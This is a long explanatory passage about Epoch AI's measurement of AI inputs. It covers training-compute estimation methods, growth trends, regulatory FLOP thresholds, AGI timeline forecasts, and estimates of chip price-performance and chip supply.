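The earliest reason given was the success of scaling laws. Epoch's *Trends in Machine Learning* traces its research on parameters, compute and data to earlier work showing that capabilities improve in a regular way as these three grow. Parameter counts were useful for forecasting because larger models were reliably better. But the scaling laws described individual families of models trained under controlled conditions. To find out how quickly the whole field was scaling up, and which input mattered most, researchers had to collect figures from many real systems.

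The date models also had parameters that nobody had measured properly, and Epoch planned from the start to help measure them. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), said that timelines were central to the organization's grant strategy and that Epoch's reports had often supplied values for its updated analysis. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, took his estimate of recent software progress from Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

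But the parameters Epoch measured weren't the ones Cotra considered most important. She told Filan that the most important was the brain's computing speed, followed by the effective horizon length, which is how long a model must act before it gets useful feedback. Neither can be estimated from trends in published AI systems. Epoch's data mostly improved the other half of her model, which predicts how much compute developers will be able to afford. In Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Ho called it convenient that compute is easier to measure than data or algorithms, which have no standard units. Epoch's focus on compute was partly due to this convenience. Still, the growth rates had a large effect on Cotra's date, so they were worth measuring even if they weren't her greatest uncertainty.

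Sevilla had another reason for putting compute ahead of data. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), he argued that analysts should track whichever input is holding developers back at the time. At that point he thought it was compute, because developers with more chips would find the extra data they needed. A shortage of data would change that priority.

Epoch's staff also wanted to produce results that people with very different expectations could use. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2070 can accept the same estimate of how fast training compute is growing while disagreeing about how much compute AGI needs. Sevilla describes his staff as split over whether advancing AI will benefit society, and former colleagues have acted on opposite views. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another co-founder, Tamay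 Besiroglu, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, which wants to help AI automate work.

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that all camps trust the organization, at least among people working on federal policy in Washington. Epoch chose that comment for its impact report, so it is weak evidence of what Epoch's critics think. Epoch has damaged this trust at least once. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and Epoch told the people who contributed problems about this only if they asked. Sevilla has since called that a mistake.

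### Laws that count FLOP

A government that wants stricter rules for the most powerful AI models has to define which models the rules cover. The EU AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

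Compute is useful for deciding which models to regulate because developers budget for it and know roughly how much they will use before training begins. Regulators can test what a model does only once it exists, and a forecast date for AGI can't be used to tell which models should be regulated. Heim also argued in 2021 that compute is easier to govern than ideas or talent, because large amounts of it take up physical space, use a lot of electricity and depend on a concentrated supply chain.

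These laws came after the volunteers started counting in 2021, so they can't explain why the counting began, but they did create a new use for the data. The 2022 compute study had already mentioned compute governance as an application, and legislators later gave that idea practical importance.

Epoch doesn't recommend policies, but its researchers estimate how many models a compute threshold would cover. The first model in their data to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that, if trends continued, about 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 under cautious assumptions and 528 under aggressive ones. The researchers warned that a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP could become difficult to operate after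 a few years, since regulators would have to supervise a fast-growing number of models unless they kept raising it. Whether a FLOP threshold would also pick out the dangerous models depends on how closely compute tracks what a model can do.

### What the money explains

Nobody at Epoch gives funding as a reason for measuring inputs, so its influence can only be inferred. Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that Open Philanthropy held about $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety. The foundation also kept needing numbers for its models of when AGI would arrive, so it could be expected to encourage people who produced them. In 2023, Epoch asked for $6.07 million over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a second general grant of $6,922,565. Cotra and Davidson, who wrote two of the foundation's three timeline reports, now hold two of the four seats on Epoch's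 board.

Money is unlikely to have been the original cause, because the volunteers published their first dataset a year before the first grant. The foundation's support does not explain a move away from dates either, since the foundation had paid for the date reports and was still updating its timelines in 2025. Its grants do help explain how a volunteer spreadsheet became an organisation with 21 full-time staff.

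More recently, paying clients probably also pushed Epoch towards nearer and more concrete questions, though Epoch hasn't said so in its published statements. In 2025 it raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators, and carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations for clients including Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, an energy research institute and investment firms. A company planning power stations needs to know how much electricity AI training will use in 2030, and has little use for a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. Sevilla says that Epoch prefers clients who make important decisions about AI and whose projects it can publish, and he describes the fees as a subsidy for its public work.

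### The argument that measurement disciplines forecasts

Behind most of the stated reasons is a more general case for measuring inputs. Its steps are scattered across the documents above, and in order they are these:

1. Forecasters can measure the inputs to AI progress by shared methods.
2. When a measurement is wrong, other people can find the error and correct it.
3. More inputs cause AI to become more capable.
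4. Therefore forecasts tied to measured inputs will beat unaided judgement.

The claim about shared methods fits compute best. Two analysts who know how a model was built, what hardware its developer used and how long training took should reach similar totals for its training compute. With data or algorithms, they might disagree about what to count. But developers keep many details of training secret, so even the shared method for estimating compute often relies on guesses.

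The volunteers used a larger sample to correct OpenAI's doubling time from 3.4 months to six months. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 200,000-fold, while one that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold, so a forecaster who relied on the earlier figure would have expected some 200 times too much compute. Survey dates can't be corrected this way. When the combined HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047, nobody could tell whether the 2022 respondents had made a mistake or had judged sensibly from the evidence available at the time.

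The argument is weakest in the step from the claim that inputs cause capability to the conclusion. Even if more compute always produces more capable AI, a forecaster can't work out when AGI will arrive without knowing how much compute it takes. After three years of collecting data, Sevilla told AXRP that AI able to work alongside people in the economy might need anything from about 10^26 to 10^36 FLOP, a ten-billion-fold range, and that he considered the orders of magnitude in between roughly equally likely. He cautioned against taking such numbers very seriously.

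Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, compared AI forecasting to a world that prepared for climate change by listening to pundits and chief executives instead of climate scientists. The comparison is useful partly because it shows what AI forecasters lack. Climate scientists measure carbon dioxide and estimate how much warming each doubling causes, likely between 2.5 and 4 degrees. AI forecasters have roughly similar measurements of compute, but no estimate nearly as narrow of how much compute AGI would require, and no past AGI to test one against.

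Measurements of compute, data and algorithms should help people forecast those inputs, for example the size of the largest training run in two years, and perhaps the results that depend closely on them. Forecasters can check whether they do by comparing old projections with what happened.

Few forecasts, also, rely on judgement alone or on measurement alone. When Epoch projected the number of models above each threshold, the first version implied an unreasonably high demand for electricity in 2030, so the researchers lowered their assumptions about investment. They also asked 13 colleagues to forecast investment and the number of models near the frontier, and chose scenarios that roughly matched the average answer. People who estimate a date for AGI can look up Epoch's doubling times first. A comparison of the two methods would therefore mostly compare different mixtures of judgement and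 measurement.

### Dates in 2026

If forecasters had given up on dates, there would be few recent ones to report. There are plenty:

| Forecasters | What they are dating | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a text-based Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a language puzzle, and learns an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI system" | One system that passes a longer, adversarial Turing test, answers questions in many subjects, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
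| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, FAOL | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

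The Metaculus dates come from the site's question list in late July 2026, when about 1,800 people had forecast the first question and 1,900 the second. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The AI Impacts answers are from December 2024, the latest from that survey.

The institute's dates in the table assume that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panellists gave this a median 80% chance. Without that assumption, their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%), so their unconditional median is later than the one in the table.

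Most of the 70-year spread comes from asking different people different questions, as it did in 2023. Metaculus users forecast when a system will pass a fixed list of tests, and a system could pass them all while being useless in many jobs. The institute's definition excludes mainly physical work but requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every other occupation, so a single occupation where AI still falls short could delay the date. One of the Metaculus questions also requires the system to assemble a model car, which takes a robot and may explain some of the four-year gap between the two.

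Epoch turned to measurement much more than the field as a whole did, but its publications still discussed dates. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two of its former researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, debated when AGI would arrive. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data and trends, used current trends to discuss what AI might do over the following years. Sevilla's 2024 interview also included figures that can be used to estimate a date. He expected the largest training runs to reach about 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, which covers three of the ten orders of magnitude in his range of 10^26 to 10^36. Taken literally, this implies about a 30% chance that developers will have enough compute by 2030, although he didn't present it as a forecast.

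Other forecasters have used the measurements directly to predict dates. In April 2025 Lifland and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Its forecast of how fast AI would improve after that cites Epoch's work. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland discussed how he had forecast the growth of effective compute.

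## Measuring training compute

When developers don't publish a model's training compute, analysts can estimate it by counting the arithmetic operations that training required, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.

### Counting operations

A neural network learns from an example, such as an image or a token of text, in two steps. In the forward pass it produces an output. In the backward pass the training software works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Each connection in the network involves one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about two FLOP per connection. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much, because it calculates how to change the parameters and also how much of the error to pass back to earlier layers. An example therefore costs about three forward passes:

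**training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP per forward pass × examples × epochs**

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. For a typical language model, the formula simplifies to 6 × parameters × tokens. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained once on 10 trillion tokens, would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

When a model activates only part of its network for each token, only the active part counts toward training compute. Papers also differ on whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two, so anyone who copies a published figure without checking how it was counted can be off by a factor of two.

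### Multiplying chips by time

If a paper doesn't describe the network in enough detail, the analyst can start from the hardware:

**training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation**

Peak speed is the maximum the manufacturer advertises. It depends on whether the chip works with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, a detail papers often leave out. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the chips achieve in practice. They fall short mainly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

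Utilisation is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists reported rates from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model, and recommends assuming 30% for large language models. According to Epoch AI's summary of their 2022 study, the volunteers who later founded Epoch had often assumed 10%. Epoch prefers counting operations when it has the details, because this doesn't require a utilisation rate.

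### AlexNet, calculated both ways

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) used both methods and published the working. One of its examples is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that helped start the deep learning boom. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs, and a forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs. Counting gives:

**1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP**

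OpenAI reported 4.7 × 10^17, probably because it rounded the inputs it printed. AlexNet's developers also wrote that training took five to six days on two chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second. OpenAI assumed that the chips achieved a third of that:

**2 × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP**

The two results are within about 6% of each other. Such close agreement is partly luck, since an assumed utilisation of 50% would have given 7.5 × 10^17. OpenAI's other comparisons show more typical differences:

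| System | Counting operations (FLOP) | Chips and time (FLOP) | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, images | 4.7 × 10^17 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq, translation | 7.3 × 10^18 | 8.1 × 10^18 | 1.1 |
| VGG, images | 8.5 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2, speech | 2.6 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^19 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search, network design | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.5 |

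Two of these figures don't match the inputs OpenAI printed beside them. The count for Seq2Seq should be about 1.1 × 10^19, and the hardware figure for VGG about 8.7 × 10^18. For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI assumed 50% utilisation. With its usual one third, the hardware figure would have been 1.4 × 10^19, about half the count. Even so, the two figures in every pair agree within a factor of two, and OpenAI was aiming only for a factor of two or three. Readers can find the two errors because OpenAI showed its working, and supporters of measurement claim this as its advantage.

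Different analysts also reach similar totals. For the first Transformer, Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, and OpenAI had estimated about 7.7 × 10^18.

### The trend of 2018

OpenAI based its 3.4-month doubling time on well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it. Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Moore's law would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. Faster chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that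 experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

Carey was right. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was two and a half years older. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as OpenAI's trend line implied, the largest model of May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, or more than 350 times as much as GPT-3.

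### Three eras

The 2022 study by Sevilla, Heim and their colleagues covered 123 systems published from 1952 onwards. Each system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for instance because it had more than 1,000 citations or was historically important. Citations take years to build up, so the researchers chose systems from 2020 onwards by judgement.

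They plotted the logarithm of each system's training compute against its publication date and fitted straight lines. The slope of a line, in orders of magnitude per year, gives the doubling time. To find out how uncertain the slopes were, they refitted the lines 1,000 times on random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between one half and two. They ended up with three groups:

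| Group | Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep learning, regular scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large scale | Late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

Until about 2010, compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law. The large-scale group starts with AlphaGo in late 2015. Its systems came from big companies and used around a hundred times as much compute as ordinary systems of the same date.

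The large-scale group is the least secure of the three. The researchers first picked its members by eye, then looked for a statistical cut-off that would reproduce their choice. Lower cut-offs lengthened the group's doubling time only slightly, from 10.3 months to at most 11.6. But Epoch AI was not confident that large-scale systems were a separate category.

The study also explains why OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months was shorter. The study's 31 systems from OpenAI's period gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's small sample had not distorted its estimate for those years much. The slower figure came mainly from adding the years after 2017, when training compute for the largest systems grew more slowly.

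Either a single trend slowed down, or OpenAI had mixed ordinary systems with a few unusually expensive ones. The researchers preferred the second explanation, partly because of cost estimates. AlphaGo Zero cost about $35 million to train, while GPT-3, just over two and a half years later, cost about $4.6 million. If DeepMind spent far more on Go than anyone had reason to spend on other systems, AlphaGo Zero shouldn't be the end point of a trend line.

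### Which models to count

By 2024 Epoch had three times as many compute estimates, and Epoch AI measured the trend again in several ways. The last two columns below are calculated from its growth rates:

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months | 1,200× |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months | 4,200× |
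| Ten largest, without the biggest AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months | 1,300× |
| Ten largest, with them | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months | 390× |
| All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months | 77,000× |
| Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months | 3,100× |

Training compute for language models as a whole grew fastest because they started small. The largest caught up with the biggest AI systems of other kinds around the time of GPT-3, and their compute then grew at about the same rate as the rest of the frontier. A forecaster who extended the 9.5× rate would be assuming that this one-time catch-up continues.

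Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero changes the five-year growth by a factor of more than three. Epoch left these two systems out because, unusually, most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. It recommended growth of 4–5× a year as a summary, but warned that the frontier trend is sensitive to such choices.

Epoch tested its estimate of 4–5× annual growth by projecting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Growth of 4× a year gives 10^25 FLOP and 5× gives 3 × 10^25, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. The test is weak because the data behind the 4–5× range already included GPT-4. Epoch repeated it using only models released before GPT-3, which gave growth rates from 3.2× to 6.9× a year. Those rates put the largest model of March 2023 between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the GPT-4 estimate,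 but after less than three years its upper end is almost nine times its lower end.

### Five times a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. By this measure, the compute trend for the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold. An Epoch AI summary from earlier that year gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for annual growth. Training costs are growing 3.5× a year, which implies that each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before.

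The hardware formula can also be used to break down the trend. Epoch AI estimated how fast each of its terms has grown for frontier models of all kinds since 2018:

- the number of chips grew by 1.69× a year
- the length of training runs grew by 1.53× a year
- the speed of each chip grew by 1.41× a year

The growth rates of chip numbers, training time and chip speed multiply to about 3.6× a year, a little less than the 4.2× Epoch found when it measured training compute directly for the same period. The two figures differ because Epoch doesn't have every detail for every model. It may know how many chips trained one model and how long training took for another. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation also seems to have improved, by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch had estimates for only 22 models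 and left it out.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A developer can always buy more chips, but there is an economic limit to how long a training run should last. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a laboratory that starts a very long run commits to hardware and methods that will be out of date before it finishes. Beyond a certain length, the laboratory would do better to start the run later.

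A simplified version of Epoch's model shows where the limit is. Suppose a laboratory must finish by a fixed date with a fixed budget, and can't change its chips or methods once the run begins. Suppose also that the effective compute a dollar buys grows continuously at a rate k per year. A run of length t has to start t years before the deadline, so what it achieves is proportional to:

**t × e^(−kt)**

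This is largest when t = 1/k. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by 3× a year and hardware price-performance by 1.35×, a combined 4.05× a year. So k is ln 4.05, or about 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 of a year, or about 8.6 months. Most of the growth comes from better algorithms. With no improvement in hardware, the best length would be about 11 months.

Since 2020, training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4× longer each year. On that trend, they would reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch estimates that the limit is between 6 and 14 months.

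After that, growth would have to come from more and faster chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power of the hardware used for frontier runs is growing at about 2.4× a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar rate, with the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubling every nine months. At 2.4× a year, training compute would grow about 80-fold in five years, compared with 3,100-fold at 5×.

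Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several data centres. But the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown by only about 2.3× a year. Training compute can grow faster than that for a while if runs take a larger share of the world's chips, but not indefinitely. A forecaster who extends the 5× trend to 2030 is therefore assuming either that the run-length limit is wrong or that developers will find the extra chips.

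### What developers keep secret

All of this depends on estimates for individual models, and developers now disclose much less than AlexNet's creators, who reported their chips and training time. In mid-2025 Epoch AI's database listed more than 900 notable models but had compute estimates for only about 400. Finding the figures for 2025 and 2026 alone would require counting entries in its public spreadsheet. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asked researchers to report their compute routinely.

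Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three levels of confidence, each with a 90% interval:

| Label | Margin of error | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× either way | The developer reports compute, or everything needed to calculate it |
| Likely | 10× either way | The analyst has to guess some details, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31× either way | The analyst has to guess the main quantities, such as chips and training time |

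GPT-4 is in the speculative group because Epoch's estimate relies on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time. The estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP with a margin of 31×, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. That range includes both the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the US threshold of 10^26. OpenAI knows the true figure and can tell a regulator, but an outsider couldn't check the claim. The projection from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is also less impressive than it looks, because it matched such an uncertain estimate.

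A large error in one model's compute estimate affects the overall growth trend less. Compute that grows 5× a year increases about 3,100-fold in five years. If an analyst calculated the growth rate from only two models five years apart and overestimated the second model's compute tenfold, the result would be about 8× a year. With dozens of models, independent errors partly cancel out. Errors in the same direction don't, and secrecy could cause them. If the developers with the largest training runs stop publishing while others continue, the published data will understate growth.

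This may already be happening. Epoch's summary from earlier in 2026 lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing 5× a year, one would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Perhaps a developer has trained such a model without disclosing it, or perhaps growth has slowed. The summary may also be out of date, since it lists a different largest data centre from Epoch's current page. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from outside.

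When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch sometimes infers its training compute from test scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve relating scores to training compute among models whose compute is known. It uses the curve to estimate compute from the score of the model in question, then combines the estimates from many benchmarks. The result is usable, but not as evidence that compute predicts test scores, because it was calculated by assuming that relationship. Epoch labels these estimates so that analysts can exclude them.

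### Compute outside the final run

Every figure so far counts only the final training run, which produces the version of the model that the developer releases. The 2022 researchers left out experiments and failed attempts because papers rarely mention the compute they used. OpenAI left them out in 2018 for a better reason, which was that it thought the compute used to train a single model was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models were.

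The final run is a small part of what a laboratory spends. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
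| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies' accounts are in dollars or yuan, while Epoch's estimates are in FLOP, so Denain and Wu had to convert. A run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second and 25% utilisation would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, which would cost a little over $2 million at $2 an hour. The prices and utilisation rates are guesses within a range, so the shares are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without one family of video models. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

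Three companies are too few to establish how the share of research compute spent on final training runs varies, but that variation matters for the trend. If a laboratory doubled its research compute and cut the share it spent on final runs from 20% to 10%, the compute of those runs wouldn't change, and a forecaster watching only them would conclude that the laboratory's investment had stalled.

Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what counts as training compute, and makes the total harder to measure. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers now often train it further by having it attempt problems and rewarding the good answers. To count these operations, an analyst needs to know how many attempts the model made and how long they were, which developers seldom disclose. The hardware method also works less well, because chips generating text run further below their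 peak speed. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix, compared with 15–35% for ordinary training.

Epoch AI records compute for later fine-tuning separately from the main total, and it excluded fine-tuned models when it broke the trend into its parts. That made sense when fine-tuning used little compute. The compute used for reinforcement learning in reasoning models then grew very quickly, although, according to Epoch AI, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could not sustain that pace. AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch AI treats as an outlier because most of its compute went into generating training data, looks less unusual now than it did in 2024. If developers come to use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for predicting text, leaving it out would understate growth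 in total training compute.

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses after it is deployed. A reasoning model can work on a question for seconds or hours and may do much better with more time, but its training compute is the same either way. To account for this compute as well as the compute used in experiments, analysts have to look at a laboratory's whole stock of chips, which Epoch AI has begun to estimate for the leading developers.

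## Measuring the supply of chips and data

The supply of installed chips limits developers' ability to train and run models, so forecasters estimate how much computation a dollar of hardware buys, how many AI chips exist, and who uses them. They have also tried to estimate how much text is left to train on, which has proved harder.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

Price-performance is the computation per second that one dollar of hardware buys. Multiplying it by the number of seconds a chip runs during its life gives roughly the FLOP per dollar in the accounting identity for effective compute.

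An early Epoch study, *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), calculated the price-performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, by dividing their speed by their price. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and his colleagues found in 2023 that the price-performance of GPUs used in machine learning doubled about every two years, or grew about 41% a year.

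The result depends on which operations the analyst counts. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts operations on 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal places. AI developers can usually use 16 or 8 bits, and newer chips process these shorter numbers much faster, so a 32-bit measure misses part of the improvement. Hobbhahn's team found that shorter formats had increased performance by up to a further factor of ten.

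The launch price of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs also grew 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). A forecaster who looked only at speed would miss this fortyfold increase.

Epoch AI now measures what buyers actually bought, quarter by quarter:

**performance per dollar = combined performance of all chips sold ÷ total spent on them**

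To compare chips that use different number formats, it multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is 6.1 × 10^11 per dollar. The average for all chips sold, adjusted for inflation, rose from 5.6 × 10^11 in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. A trend line through the twelve quarters shows growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, so price-performance doubles every 1.7 years.

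The improvement was uneven. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A trend fitted in mid-2024 would have implied that progress had nearly stopped. Three years of data contain only one full change of generation, so the 49% rate is probably less certain than its interval suggests. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives a rate of 40%.

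A change in who buys which chips can also change average price-performance. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturers, because until recently they didn't sell them. By this measure, one of Google's chips, the TPU v6e, gave almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in late 2025, while Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much. Part of Google's advantage exists because Nvidia's prices include its profit margin, while the TPU's price includes none for Google. If Google had bought more of its own chips and everyone else had bought fewer of Nvidia's, average price-performance would have risen even if no chip had improved.

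Large computer clusters offer a rough check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which uses a dataset of more than 500 systems, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost doubled every 13 months. Performance therefore grew about 2.5× a year and cost 1.9×, so performance per dollar grew only about 33% a year. At that rate, computation becomes about four times cheaper over five years, compared with about seven times cheaper at 49%.

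Neither rate measures what developers pay to rent chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting GPUs rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. The 49% trend covers only purchases and ends in December 2025.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Chipmakers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from revenue in company accounts, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 521,000 B200 chips in the first quarter of 2025 at around $37,000 each, for a total of $19.3 billion. Computing capacity can be expressed as a number of H100 chips, or H100-equivalents. A B200 has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so these sales added 1.3 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.1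 to 1.5 million.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the sales data Epoch released in January 2026 showed a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts of power.

An early estimate of the growth trend, based on every quarter from 2022, showed the capacity sold per quarter growing 3.3× a year. Epoch AI has since split the period in two. Sales grew roughly 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, and about 2.5× a year from 2024 onwards. Extending the 3.3× trend for five years would give nearly 400-fold growth, four times as much as the 2.5× trend, because it would carry part of the 2023 surge into every later year. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next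 generation, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales for the quarter ending in July 2026.

Sales figures overstate the number of chips in use because data centres take time to install them. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. The lag affects estimates of the growth rate less than estimates of one company's share of the world's compute, which could be a third higher under the longer lag.

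### Turning megawatts into chips

Sales figures don't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but rents much of it out. Epoch therefore has to estimate each leading developer's compute use by combining whatever that developer has disclosed.

OpenAI has disclosed the most. By its own account, its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023. A year later the figure was 0.6 GW, and OpenAI's estimate for December 2025 was 1.9 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert those figures into chips:

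1. Adjust the 1.9 GW for rounding, for possible errors, and for a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other building loads. The median comes out at 1.95 GW.
2. Assume that the chips OpenAI added each year match Nvidia's sales that year, shifted by a quarter or so for installation.
3. Divide the power among those chips, using the electricity each one needs along with its share of the server and other equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a Blackwell GB200 about 2,090.
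4. Convert the chips into H100-equivalents.

The estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It depends a good deal on the mix of chips. On the same power, a fleet made up entirely of H100s would come to about 1.3 million and a fleet of GB200s to about 2.4 million, since each GB200 does 2.5 times the work of an H100 on less than one and a half times the electricity.

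Epoch checked its power-based estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the going hourly prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the power estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 and power implies 384,000. Both calculations depend on figures from OpenAI or its investors, but they would be unlikely to agree this well if either were badly wrong.

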